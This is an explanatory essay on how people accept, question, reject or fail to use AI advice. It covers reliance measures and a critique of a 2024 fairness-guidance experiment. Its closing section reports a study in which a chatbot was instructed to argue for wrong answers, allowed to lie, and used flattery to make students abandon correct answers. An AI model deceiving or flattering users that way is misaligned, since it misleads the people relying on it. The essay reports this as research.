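# How people respond to AI advice: accepting it, questioning but following it, rejecting it, or being unable to use it

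## Advice from algorithms and how following it is measured

AI advice is an algorithm's recommendation on a particular case. Doctors get such advice on diagnoses, judges on bail, and recruiters on job applicants. A person makes the final decision, and some laws depend on that person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment on fairness training, participants fell into three groups: those who accepted an algorithm's guidance, some of them after questioning it; those who rejected it; and those who wanted to accept it but could not use it. The evidence available for telling these responses apart is mostly a record of what the algorithm recommended and what the person decided.

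In a lending vignette from *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), an algorithm uses an applicant's credit history, income and demographic details to give a loan manager a credit score. The manager then accepts or rejects the application and, if accepting it, sets an interest rate. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which the loan officer adds the ability to consider exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change or a period of hardship, and depart from the recommendation. A final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation is an override.

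Suppose instead that the bank's system produced an instruction for the officer to give less weight to postcode and more to repayment history in every application. This would be AI guidance, which the officer then applies to many cases. If the system granted or refused loans without an officer deciding, the decision would be fully automated and there would be no advice to follow. An observer can measure whether the officer follows advice by comparing the recommendation with the decision. Guidance doesn't include a recommendation on each case, so the observer has to infer from a series of decisions whether the officer changed the weight given to each factor.

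### Trust, intention, act and result

An officer may trust an algorithm's score, intend to follow it, follow it, and decide well, but each of these can happen without the others. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See that later research still relies on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes the person's intention to use the system. The intention then leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow, but they often get in the way. An operator may trust an automated aid and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

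Other researchers use "trust" to mean an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two usages by describing trust as an intention that results when a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk. A questionnaire about trust may therefore measure either the attitude or the intention. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, uses the clear label "intended reliance" for participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This does not measure how often participants followed advice.

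Following advice means acting as it says, whatever the person thinks of it, and researchers usually call this reliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. For example, an officer who has to review forty files in one afternoon may follow a score she distrusts. The AI practitioners whom Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* also distinguished trust from reliance, though there were only seven of them.

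In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the system correlated only loosely with their following of its advice (r = 0.425). The self-reports accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in behaviour (r² ≈ 0.18).

An officer can reach a wrong decision by following bad advice or by overriding good advice, so the quality of a decision is separate from whether the officer followed the advice.

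### Following too much, too little and well

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available information shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice while accepting the same or worse advice from a person. Neither can be identified from a single decision alone. A loan officer who approves a bad loan on the system's recommendation shows automation bias only if she had other information that weighed against approval. If she overrides the system, she shows algorithm aversion only if she would have taken the same advice from a colleague.

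Researchers do not always keep to this. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision, and attaches a likely bias to each. It lists algorithmic aversion for a person who starts out right, receives wrong advice and sticks to the right answer, though that person may simply have known the answer.

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticize this definition because it judges each choice by how the case turned out. If, on everything a person can see, a recommendation has a 90% chance of being right and her own contrary view has a 10% chance, following the recommendation is sensible, but the usual definition will count that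 choice as over-reliance one time in ten. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is instead how often a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would choose the AI's recommendation when it conflicts with the person's own judgment. This benchmark is fairer to the person but much harder to compute, since the researcher needs the person's independent judgment and an estimate of how much the information in each case was worth.

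### Why research counted only two responses

Researchers were recording responses to advice as acceptance or rejection before they studied AI advice. Psychologists who studied advice between people used a "judge-advisor" set-up, in which one person (the judge) receives a recommendation from another and decides what to do with it. They usually measured whether the judge accepted it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a surge of AI studies, beginning around 2020, adopted this design with an algorithm as the adviser. The algorithms typically predicted a single label, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or deceptive, and a person can do little with a label except adopt it or not. Lending and bail decisions, which were also common subjects, have yes-or-no outcomes too.

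Lee and See acknowledged that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree, but they treated it as binary to make it easier to discuss misuse (relying on automation when one shouldn't) and disuse (rejecting it when it would help).

The simplification is harder to apply to language models. A model may give arguments for both options, or recommend one for reasons of mixed quality, and Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who agrees with the model's argument but ignores its recommendation has relied on it. I don't think the problem starts with language models, though.

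Even when advice is a plain yes-or-no recommendation, "accept" and "reject" can describe either what a person did or why they did it. In the strict sense, accepting advice means deciding to follow it because its content is persuasive or its source is trusted. A person may also question some or all of the advice but still follow it, wholly or in part. Rejecting advice means receiving it and deciding not to follow it. Someone who is unable to use advice wants to follow it but can't, because it is unclear, too complex or hard to act on. A form that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record most of these differences.

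### The measures

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. A bank can compute it from its files in minutes, but it includes every case in which the officer would have decided the same way alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first decision already matches the advice.

The switch rate leaves those cases out. The person decides, sees the advice and decides again, and the researcher looks only at cases in which the first decision differed from the advice:

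switch rate = switches to the advised answer / cases of initial disagreement

If an officer at first disagrees with the system in 30 cases out of 100 and then switches to its recommendation in 12 of them, the switch rate is 12/30, or 40%. The percentage depends on the denominator: Campagner and colleagues also use a measure that divides the same 12 switches by all 100 recommendations, which would give 12%.

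Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was correct, so researchers also measure following separately for correct and incorrect advice. For yes-or-no questions where people's answers are recorded before they see the advice, researchers mainly use two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. A perfect score on each is 1.

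*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) reports an experiment with 462 working adults that shows why helpful and harmful switches need to be counted separately. Some participants used an AI that acknowledged their perspective and personalised its advice, while the others received the same recommendations in neutral wording. The friendlier version multiplied the odds of a helpful switch by 1.8 and the odds of a harmful one by 1.5, and the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant. If only the overall switch rate were measured, the friendly AI would look more effective. The design limits what can be concluded, because the AI always recommended whichever answer the participant had not chosen, so it could be right only when they were wrong.

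*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 of them, while 10 measured relative AI reliance, 8 the agreement rate and 8 the switch rate. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these cruder measures are presumably more common in the wider literature than the counts suggest.

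Of the 22 experiments, 20 asked for a decision before showing the advice. In many workplaces, people see the advice before they decide, as when an officer opens a file that already contains a score. Asking for a first decision can also change the behaviour under study, because people may anchor on their initial guess. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. For example, if 40% of the control group disagree with the recommendation on a case but only 25% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 37.5%. This rate describes the group and does not show which individuals changed their minds.

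For numerical judgments there is a finer measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 40%, the system estimates it at 60%, and she settles on 55%. Her weight on advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means she did not move, 1 means she adopted the system's estimate, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Some published versions, including the one in Campagner and colleagues' table, take the absolute value of both differences, which loses the direction of the change. An officer who reacted to the 60% by dropping from 40% to 25% would also score 0.75, while the signed formula gives −0.75.

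The weight on advice can show partial following, which the yes-or-no measures cannot, but it doesn't show the reason for it. The officer who moved to 55 may have found the system's figure mostly convincing, or she may have disbelieved it and moved most of the way to be safe.

### Three reviewers and 100 cases

Suppose a system's recommendation is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and wrong in the other 20. With only two possible answers, overriding a recommendation always turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The number of right final decisions is therefore the number of the 80 right recommendations that people follow plus the number of the 20 wrong ones that they override. Schoeffer and colleagues use this identity to separate reliance from decision quality.

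| Reviewer | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Agreement rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 90% | 70 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80 |

Two reviewers each receive 100 recommendations from a system, 20 of them wrong. Reviewer A overrides ten of the wrong ones, which cuts the errors to 10, while Reviewer B overrides ten of the right ones, which raises the errors to 30. Both agree with the system 90% of the time, so an auditor who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell them apart. Calculating the rate separately for right and wrong advice distinguishes them, because A follows all of the right advice and half of the wrong, while B follows 87.5% of the right advice and all of the wrong.

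Overriding an algorithm's prediction is not necessarily a sign of vigilance. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a lender who overrides a favourable but uncertain prediction and refuses the loan. If such refusals correlate with a protected characteristic such as race, human review leaves the refused applicants worse off than the model alone would.

People can also make more right decisions without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice on 61.8% of trials when they received a single overall recommendation, and on 66.9% when they received more detailed advice and explanations. The conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, but not in how well they told right advice from wrong. Because the AI was right on 75% of trials, following it more often was enough to raise the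 score, and a participant who always followed it would have scored 75%.

Guo and colleagues separate the error of following advice too often or too rarely from the error of following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions and found that participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

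Reviewer C doubts all 20 wrong recommendations but overrides none of them, and gets 80 right. C notices twice as many of the system's errors as A corrected, but the log doesn't record doubts. A colleague who approved every recommendation unread would have the same row in the table, even though the table already separates right advice from wrong. The two would need different help, because C has to become willing or able to act on a doubt, while the colleague has to start reading the files.

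Recording C's decision before showing the advice would narrow the possibilities. Had C entered "refuse" before seeing "approve", the log would show a switch. But C could have had doubts without deciding to refuse, and the log would not show the reason for a switch. C may have found a good reason in the advice, deferred to a system with a strong record, or given way while still unconvinced. The last explanation is plausible because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

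Overrides are just as hard to interpret. B may have considered ten recommendations and rejected them. But a loan officer may want to follow a credit score and be unable to work out what interest rate it implies. If she then sets a rate that does not fit the score, her file will look like a rejection. Real logs also contain less information than the table, which assumes that someone knows the right answer in every case. A bank learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, but seldom whether the applicants it refused would have done so.

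Researchers cannot tell from records of decisions alone how a person responded to advice. They also need evidence of what the person thought and intended, such as notes made at the time, remarks spoken aloud during the task or interview answers. They still need the records, because people's accounts of how much they relied on the advice match their behaviour only loosely.

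## The fairness experiment behind the three categories

*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) introduced the sorting of responses into "accepted", "rejected" and "confused". Its experiment recorded people's decisions and asked for written reasons. The researchers built a system that estimates how a person judges others, computes how the same person would judge if two groups received favourable decisions at the same rate, and shows them the difference. Three of the four researchers had already tried the method on an income-prediction task in *Mitigating Unconscious Biases by Machine Teaching and Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (Yang, Arai and Baba, 2021), which reported a corrective effect on people who judged unfairly.

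The system gives AI guidance rather than advice on each case. Yang and colleagues liken ordinary decision support to training wheels that never come off. They wanted people to judge fairly later, when no AI was available, such as in a face-to-face interview.

Telling people that they are biased had not been enough to change their behaviour. Yang and colleagues cite a company that tested its employees for unconscious gender bias, showed them their results and gave them a course on stereotypes. Attitudes improved, but the employees chose women as mentors at the same rate as before. A 1994 theory by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke holds that to correct a bias, a person has to know it is there, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and adjust their response accordingly. The company's programme had helped with awareness and motivation but had not taught employees how to adjust,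 which the guidance does.

### How the system works

The participant first judges 100 profiles, for example by marking each person's income as high or low. The system then fits a logistic regression to the answers. This statistical model gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted attributes of a profile and converts the total into the probability that the participant would answer "high". Yang and colleagues call it the student model. A large positive weight on education means the participant, knowingly or not, tends to answer "high" for educated people.

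A second model, the teacher, learns from the same answers, but its training adds a penalty when the two groups receive favourable decisions at different rates. The standard is demographic parity:

Pr[ŷ = 1 | z = 1] = Pr[ŷ = 1 | z = 0]

Here ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, z = 1 means the person is in the privileged group (White people in the income task, men in the credit task), and z = 0 means the person is not.

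The teacher never receives the real incomes. It reproduces the participant's own pattern of judgment as closely as the penalty allows, so it is not a reliable guide to who earns what. Its guidance is correct only in the sense that it aims for demographic parity, so a participant with another view of fairness can disagree with it without being wrong. For some participants, the teacher was less fair than they were, and Yang and colleagues excluded those participants before the main study.

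The system next has to choose which profiles to use as examples. Yang and colleagues use a method called iterative machine teaching, which assumes that the student makes a small correction to its weights after each example:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∂L(f(x), y)/∂w

In this formula wₜ is the student's current set of weights, x is the profile, y is the answer the example teaches, and f(x) is the student's own prediction. L measures how far that prediction is from y, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The system works out where each possible example would move the student and picks the one that leaves the smallest distance to the teacher's weights, w*:

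‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖²

Suppose only working hours (+1 for long, −1 for short) and race (+1 for White, −1 for non-White) matter. The student's weights are 0.5 on hours and 1.0 on race, while the teacher's are 1.0 and 0. The squared distance between them is 0.5² + 1.0² = 1.25. For logistic regression, the correction is η(y − p)x, where p is the student's probability of "high" and y is 1 if the right answer is "high". Let η be 1.

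One candidate example is a non-White person who works long hours. The student's total is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the student predicts "low". The teacher's total is 1.0, so the teacher predicts "high". Teaching "high" raises the student's weight on hours by 0.62, to 1.12, and lowers the weight on race by 0.62, to 0.38. The squared distance between the student's and teacher's weights falls to about 0.16.

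Another candidate is a White person who works long hours. The student's total is 1.5 and its probability is 0.82, so both models predict "high". Teaching "high" adds 0.18 to both weights, raising them to 0.68 and 1.18. The squared distance rises to about 1.50 because the example increases the weight on race as well as the weight on hours. The system would therefore show the non-White person.

People may not learn the way the formula assumes. The system partly allows for this by refitting both models after each round of answers. Yang and colleagues do not report whether participants' weights ended up closer to the teacher's. They could have calculated that distance from the answers they collected, to measure how far each person actually followed the guidance.

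The participant sees how often they have favoured each group, followed by examples from profiles they have already judged. In one example, the participant had predicted a low income for a 50-year-old self-employed Asian man from the Philippines who worked 50 hours a week, and the screen showed that a fair judge would have predicted a high one. Below this, the same profile appears twice, coloured on the left by the participant's estimated criteria and on the right by the fair criteria. Blue attributes point to a high income and red ones to a low income, and only the five attributes with the largest weights are coloured.

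The criteria a fair model uses can look arbitrary, because a model that has to equalise rates between White and non-White people can use any attribute that correlates with race, such as country of origin. This may be why some participants doubted the system's use of country of origin.

### Scoring unfairness and changes of criteria

Yang and colleagues measure unfairness as the gap that demographic parity forbids:

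unfairness = Pr[ŷ = 1 | z = 1] − Pr[ŷ = 1 | z = 0]

In the paper's sample screen, a participant has predicted high incomes for 25.4% of White people and 12.2% of non-White people. The unfairness score is 25.4 − 12.2 = 13.2 percentage points, or 0.132. A score of 0 means equal rates, and a negative score means the participant favours the group that is usually at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues chose the profiles so that high incomes were equally common in both groups, and did the same for credit risk. A perfectly accurate participant would therefore score 0, so nobody had to give up accuracy to be fair by this standard.

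The score can be positive or negative, so a lower score is not always fairer. A participant who goes from +13 points to −13 is just as biased, but in the opposite direction. In the slides for their conference talk, Yang, Arai and colleagues (2024) label any fall in the score as an improvement. They acknowledge in the paper that some participants overcorrected, and that most tried to reduce unfairness by favouring non-White people or women. The number of people whose scores fell is therefore an upper limit on the number who became fairer.

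The other measure concerns the attributes that people say they use. Before and after the treatment, participants named up to five attributes that had mattered to their judgments. The change rate is 1 minus the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

change rate = 1 − |A_pre ∩ A_post| / |A_pre ∪ A_post|

Suppose a participant first names education, occupation, age and working hours, and later names education, occupation, working hours, marital status and country of origin. Three attributes are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the change rate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The rate ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

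This measure is coarse. Replacing just one of five attributes gives a change rate of 0.33, however little that attribute mattered. But a person who used to treat marriage as a sign of low income and now treats it as a sign of high income would score 0, because marital status is on both lists.

### Who took part and what they did

Yang and colleagues recruited 459 people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. In the income task, participants played a landlord who wanted a high-income tenant and had to treat White and non-White applicants equally. In the credit task, they played a loan examiner who had to pick out high-risk borrowers while treating men and women equally. The instructions defined equal treatment as the same percentage in each group. The profiles came from US census records and a German credit dataset, and each had a photograph of a face.

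Everyone judged 100 profiles as a pre-test, and only people with an unfairness score of about 0.03 or more could continue. That cutoff had separated out the most biased third of participants in an earlier trial. After this and the other exclusions, Yang and colleagues randomly assigned the remaining 99 people to two conditions. The guidance condition had 49 people (39 on the income task and 10 on the credit task). The other 50 (37 on the income task and 13 on the credit task) saw only their bias figures, such as the 25.4% and 12.2% above, with a note that the closer the two figures were, the fairer their decisions.

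Both groups then went through five rounds, receiving their treatment and judging 20 profiles in each. They finished with a post-test of 100 profiles and a questionnaire. In total, they made 300 judgments in an average of 47 minutes, which is less than ten seconds per judgment even counting the time spent on guidance and questionnaires.

Participants earned $2.50 for the pre-test and $7.50 for the rest of the experiment. They could earn another $7.50 by meeting targets for accuracy and fairness, and the most accurate 10% received a further $7.50. Participants who thought the fairness standard was wrong still had a financial reason to meet it, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many people would follow such guidance without a reward. At work, though, an employer's targets might have a similar effect to these bonuses.

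The participants were also far removed from the people they judged. All 99 were of Asian origin, and the profiles described people in the United States or borrowers from a German dataset. Some participants said racism was hard to notice where they lived. Loan officers who know their applicants and are accountable for their decisions might respond differently.

### What differed between the groups

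Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the income and credit tasks and analysed the two tasks together. Because just 23 people did the credit task, they could have detected only a large difference. Their comparisons of the two conditions are below.

| Outcome | Measure | Guidance group compared with bias-figures group |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in unfairness | Unfairness scores before and after | No significant difference |
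| Willingness to follow the advice | Rating from 1 to 5 | No significant difference |
| Reconsideration of fairness | Rating from 1 to 5 | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| Confidence in own fairness | Rating from 1 to 5 | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| Change of criteria | Change rate of named attributes | Higher (p < 0.05) |

Many people in both groups became fairer, as measured by the unfairness score. In a talk later that year, *Toward Diversity-Aware Human-AI Decision Making*, Baba (2024) said that 71% of participants had improved with the guidance, which would be 35 people if the figure refers to the 49 who received it. Yang (2024) wrote in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making* that the approach "effectively promotes fairness". The experiment does not establish this, because people who saw two percentages and no guidance also improved, and there was no group that received neither.

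An untreated group might well have improved too, because Yang and colleagues selected people for high scores, which are partly due to chance. If a participant marked a fifth of all profiles as high income and ignored race, chance alone would give their score a standard deviation of about 8 points over 100 profiles, of which about 37 are White. Roughly 36% of such participants would score above the 3-point threshold and be classed as biased. On a second test, their average score would fall towards zero without any teaching, an effect known as regression to the mean. The fall was probably smaller in the actual experiment, since Yang and colleagues used the same profiles throughout and some of the luck would repeat, but with a threshold of only 3 points it could still have been substantial.

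Practice may also help. In a rental-housing experiment, *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023) found that people who went back to deciding alone after using an AI aid no longer showed significant racial unfairness. This held whether or not the aid was biased and whether or not it gave explanations.

The conditions may not have worked equally well, even though the difference between them was not significant. With groups of 49 and 50, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, and it would often miss a smaller one. Yang and colleagues plot each person's scores but give no average reduction for either group, so readers cannot tell how large a difference is consistent with the data.

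The two groups seem to have reached similar unfairness scores in different ways. Someone told that they marked 25.4% of White people and 12.2% of non-White people as high earners can close the gap by marking more non-White people to fill a quota, without changing their view of what indicates a high income. The unfairness score doesn't distinguish this from a change in how they judge. Many people in the bias-figures group adjusted their numbers this way, and only one of the 50 described changing their criteria independently. Of the 49 people who received guidance, 19 noticed a specific bias in their own criteria, such as relying on education or job title, compared with 3 in the bias-figures group.

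The guidance also seems to have drawn attention away from the quota. In the bias-figures group, 14 people objected to equalising the percentages. People who received guidance saw the same percentages on their screens, but Yang and colleagues saw no such backlash among these participants, who argued about the coloured criteria instead.

The higher change rate is weaker evidence than the written answers. The guidance group had just spent five rounds looking at profiles with certain attributes highlighted. When they answered the questionnaire about which attributes had mattered, some people may have named the highlighted ones even if they hadn't used them.

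Lower confidence is not necessarily a gain either. People who received guidance became less sure that their decisions were fair, but their scores did not improve significantly less than the other group's. Some of them learned something about their own habits, but 9 of the 49 said the guidance left them unsure what fairness was.

### Sorting the 49 responses

The three categories come from the written answers. One author read them and drew up a list of themes, two authors assigned the answers to those themes, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often they disagreed. For the 49 people who received guidance, the paper gives these counts:

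| Response to the guidance | People |
|---|---|
| Accepted it after examining it and finding it persuasive | 21 |
| Rejected it | 11 |
| Wanted to accept it but could not use it | 4 |
| No count given | 13 |
| All who received guidance | 49 |

The three published counts add up to 36, which leaves out 13 people, more than a quarter of the group. The paper also mentions "a few" people who simply followed the guidance because it came from an AI or because they were unsure of their own judgment, but it gives no exact number. If all 13 did this, simple deference would have been more common than rejection. Some of them may instead have written too little to classify.

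Yang and colleagues also give no count of the people who questioned the guidance but followed it. They describe this response as part of acceptance and say that it occurred only among people who received guidance. At least two participants quoted in that discussion fit the description, since they doubted some of the criteria and found others convincing. The paper does not make clear whether such people are among the 21 or the uncounted 13. The evidence for this response is therefore a description and a few quotations.

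The questionnaire may have encouraged participants to report doubts. One item asked whether they had any doubts about the advice or agreed with any of it. Someone who had followed the advice without questioning it could have come up with a doubt only when asked. The question also came after the last judgment, so the answers cannot show whether a doubt arose before or after the person followed the advice.

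All the categories depend on people's accounts of their own reasons. Yang and colleagues do not report unfairness scores or change rates for each category, so the paper does not show whether the 21 people who accepted the guidance changed their judgments more than the 11 who rejected it. This matters because some of the rejecters said they had noticed a bias of their own and adjusted for it. Eleven people also reported no change in their criteria, but they cannot be exactly the same 11 who rejected the guidance, because one person who reported no change said the guidance had confirmed the criteria they already used.

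The count of 4 people who couldn't use the guidance is probably too low. Before the main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether people in the guidance condition could read the coloured display, and kept only those who passed. They do not report how many failed. Those who failed would probably have fallen into the third category, but they were excluded before they could be counted. The 4 who were counted could read the colours but still could not act on them, in some cases because they did not know which attribute to put first.

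Even without this problem the number would be imprecise, since four out of 49 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 19%. The test may also have affected the comparison between the two conditions, because the paper describes it only for the guidance group. If the bias-figures group did not have to pass it, the guidance group contained more people who were good at reading such displays, and perhaps more who were willing to think about their criteria.

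### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a study that applies its three categories to new participants. Arai's (2026) Japanese-language poster on her research unit's work, *AI利用における安全・信頼のための課題の検討および対処方法の開発*, lists only the 2021 and 2024 papers for this method.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. In it, 48 people in the United States decided whether to grant parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Each person went through all three, in varying order. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts, and made the recommendations wrong half the time. Unlike the 2024 system, the chart described the AI's bias and did not address the participant's own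 criteria.

The gap between the rates at which participants denied parole to Black and White candidates averaged 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 19 with a recommendation and 14 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people fairer. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart. Because the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of which race it favored, chance would produce larger average gaps when there were fewer decisions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but people who tossed a coin for every candidate would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly those in the study.

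After an introductory video, participants in Daish and colleagues' study correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also rated the version with the chart as the hardest to use. Daish and colleagues removed nobody for misreading the chart, so their sample still included the kind of participant the 2024 experiment screened out. If people found the coloured profiles about as hard to read as this chart, the screening test could have excluded far more people than the four in the third category.

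## Accepting advice through persuasion or deference

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 21 people found the guidance persuasive, while a few simply deferred to it. Similarly, a loan officer who changes a refusal to an approval on a system's recommendation may have found something in the file that she had missed, or she may have decided that the system's judgment was probably better than hers.

### Two routes to the same decision

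Persuasion works through the content of the advice. The officer reads the file and forms at least a tentative view, then compares the recommendation with the file. If the system cites two years of regular repayments that she overlooked, she confirms that they are in the file, decides that they outweigh the applicant's recent job change, and approves the loan. She could now defend the approval without mentioning the system.

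Each of these steps can fail. She may read the recommendation first and let it shape how she reads the whole file, so she has no independent view to compare with it. She may not know enough to tell a good reason from a bad one, or she may look only for evidence that fits the advice. Some errors can't be detected from a single file, such as when a system rates men slightly above equally creditworthy women.

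Deference means accepting advice because of its source. The officer notices that the system disagrees with her and asks herself whether it is more likely to be right than she is. She may trust its record, lack confidence in her own judgment, or think that checking would take more time than the case justifies. She then adopts the recommendation, and would have adopted the opposite one just as readily. The quality of her decision depends on whether her belief about the system is accurate, and if that belief is wrong for this case, nothing in the process will alert her.

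Researchers can separate persuasion from deference by changing one thing at a time. If people follow the same recommendation more often when it is attributed to a different source, they are responding to the source. If they follow it more often when it comes with an argument, the argument's content or presentation must be making a difference. Persuasion and deference often mix, since someone who trusts a system will probably read its reasons more charitably.

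### Physicians thinking aloud

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) recorded what people said while deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. The participants were 68 novice physicians, more than half of them still medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists. The system gave a one-line recommendation with no reasons, and the study predates the spread of chatbots.

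Each participant decided whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For the first patient they had only a CT scan. For the other two they also had a table of lung measurements and a recommendation, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers told participants that the system was 90% accurate. They had picked clear cases in which the scan and the table pointed to the correct diagnosis, so a participant who read them carefully could catch the wrong recommendation.

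In the main group of 47 novices, 77% were right without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. The improvement with right advice was only marginally significant, while the drop with wrong advice was clearly significant. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong recommendation, 36 had initially read the case correctly, but only 24 gave the correct diagnosis, so at least 12 gave up a correct view. With right advice, at least 4 of the 8 who had started out wrong switched to the correct diagnosis.

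Jussupow and colleagues sorted the recordings into five decision patterns:

| Pattern | What the physician did | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Found that the advice matched their own view, or built their view on the advice | Missed the error |
| Belief conformity | Weighed trust in the system against trust in themselves, without rechecking the data | Missed the error if they trusted the system more |
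| Self-justification | Went back over the data behind their own view | Caught the error if that view was right |
| System-justification | Looked for data that would explain the advice, as correct or as a malfunction | Missed the error if they found support for the advice |
| Active consideration | Rechecked both their own reasoning and the system's | Usually caught the error |

Belief conformity includes the clearest cases of deference. One physician correctly concluded that the patient had COPD, saw that the AI disagreed, and asked herself how accurate she and the AI each were. She said she would want an expert's advice, then switched to the wrong answer without looking at the scan again. Another said that "if in doubt, I would trust the AI".

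People can defer to AI advice without realizing it when they think the advice confirms their own judgment. Some novices, mostly students with little clinical experience, started from the recommendation and interpreted the scan to fit it. They never experienced a disagreement, so they would probably have told an interviewer that the system had agreed with them. Novices interpreted the scan this way less often in a second group of 21, who saw the recommendation only after the scan and the table.

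Deference can also look like persuasion. One physician had noted several signs of COPD when he saw the recommendation "NO COPD". He looked for a diagnosis that would fit both the signs and the recommendation, and settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that can be a sign of COPD. He had examined the data and could give a reason for his answer, but he had considered only that he might be wrong, not that the system might be. Another physician in the same position rechecked the whole scan, considered whether the damage was milder than in the previous patient, and kept her correct diagnosis. Persuasion requires a check like hers, which could have led her to accept the advice if the scan had supported it.

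The experienced radiologists relied more than the novices on their own reading of the scan. They more often ignored advice that disagreed with them, even when the advice was right, and more often looked for a compromise diagnosis like the emphysema one. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', though only a very large difference would show up in a group of 12.

### Arguments and bare recommendations

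Chatbots can argue for their recommendations, which gives them more ways to persuade people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments that measured how much difference this makes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then received advice on five of them and answered those five again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

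The third experiment, with 420 students, compared a conversation of up to five minutes with a single line stating the supposed correct answer. For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that students had given with 95% confidence on average. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows the share who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

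| Form of advice | Students learned the correct answers | After four right recommendations | After four wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Single line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Single line | No | 19% | 16% |

Across all conditions, 17% of students gave way to the single line and 42% to a conversation. The line contained no reasons, so the students who followed it were mostly deferring. The conversation added 25 percentage points, but arguments may not account for the whole increase. When Jones and colleagues analysed the assistants' opening messages, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success after they controlled for what the participant had written first. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the success.

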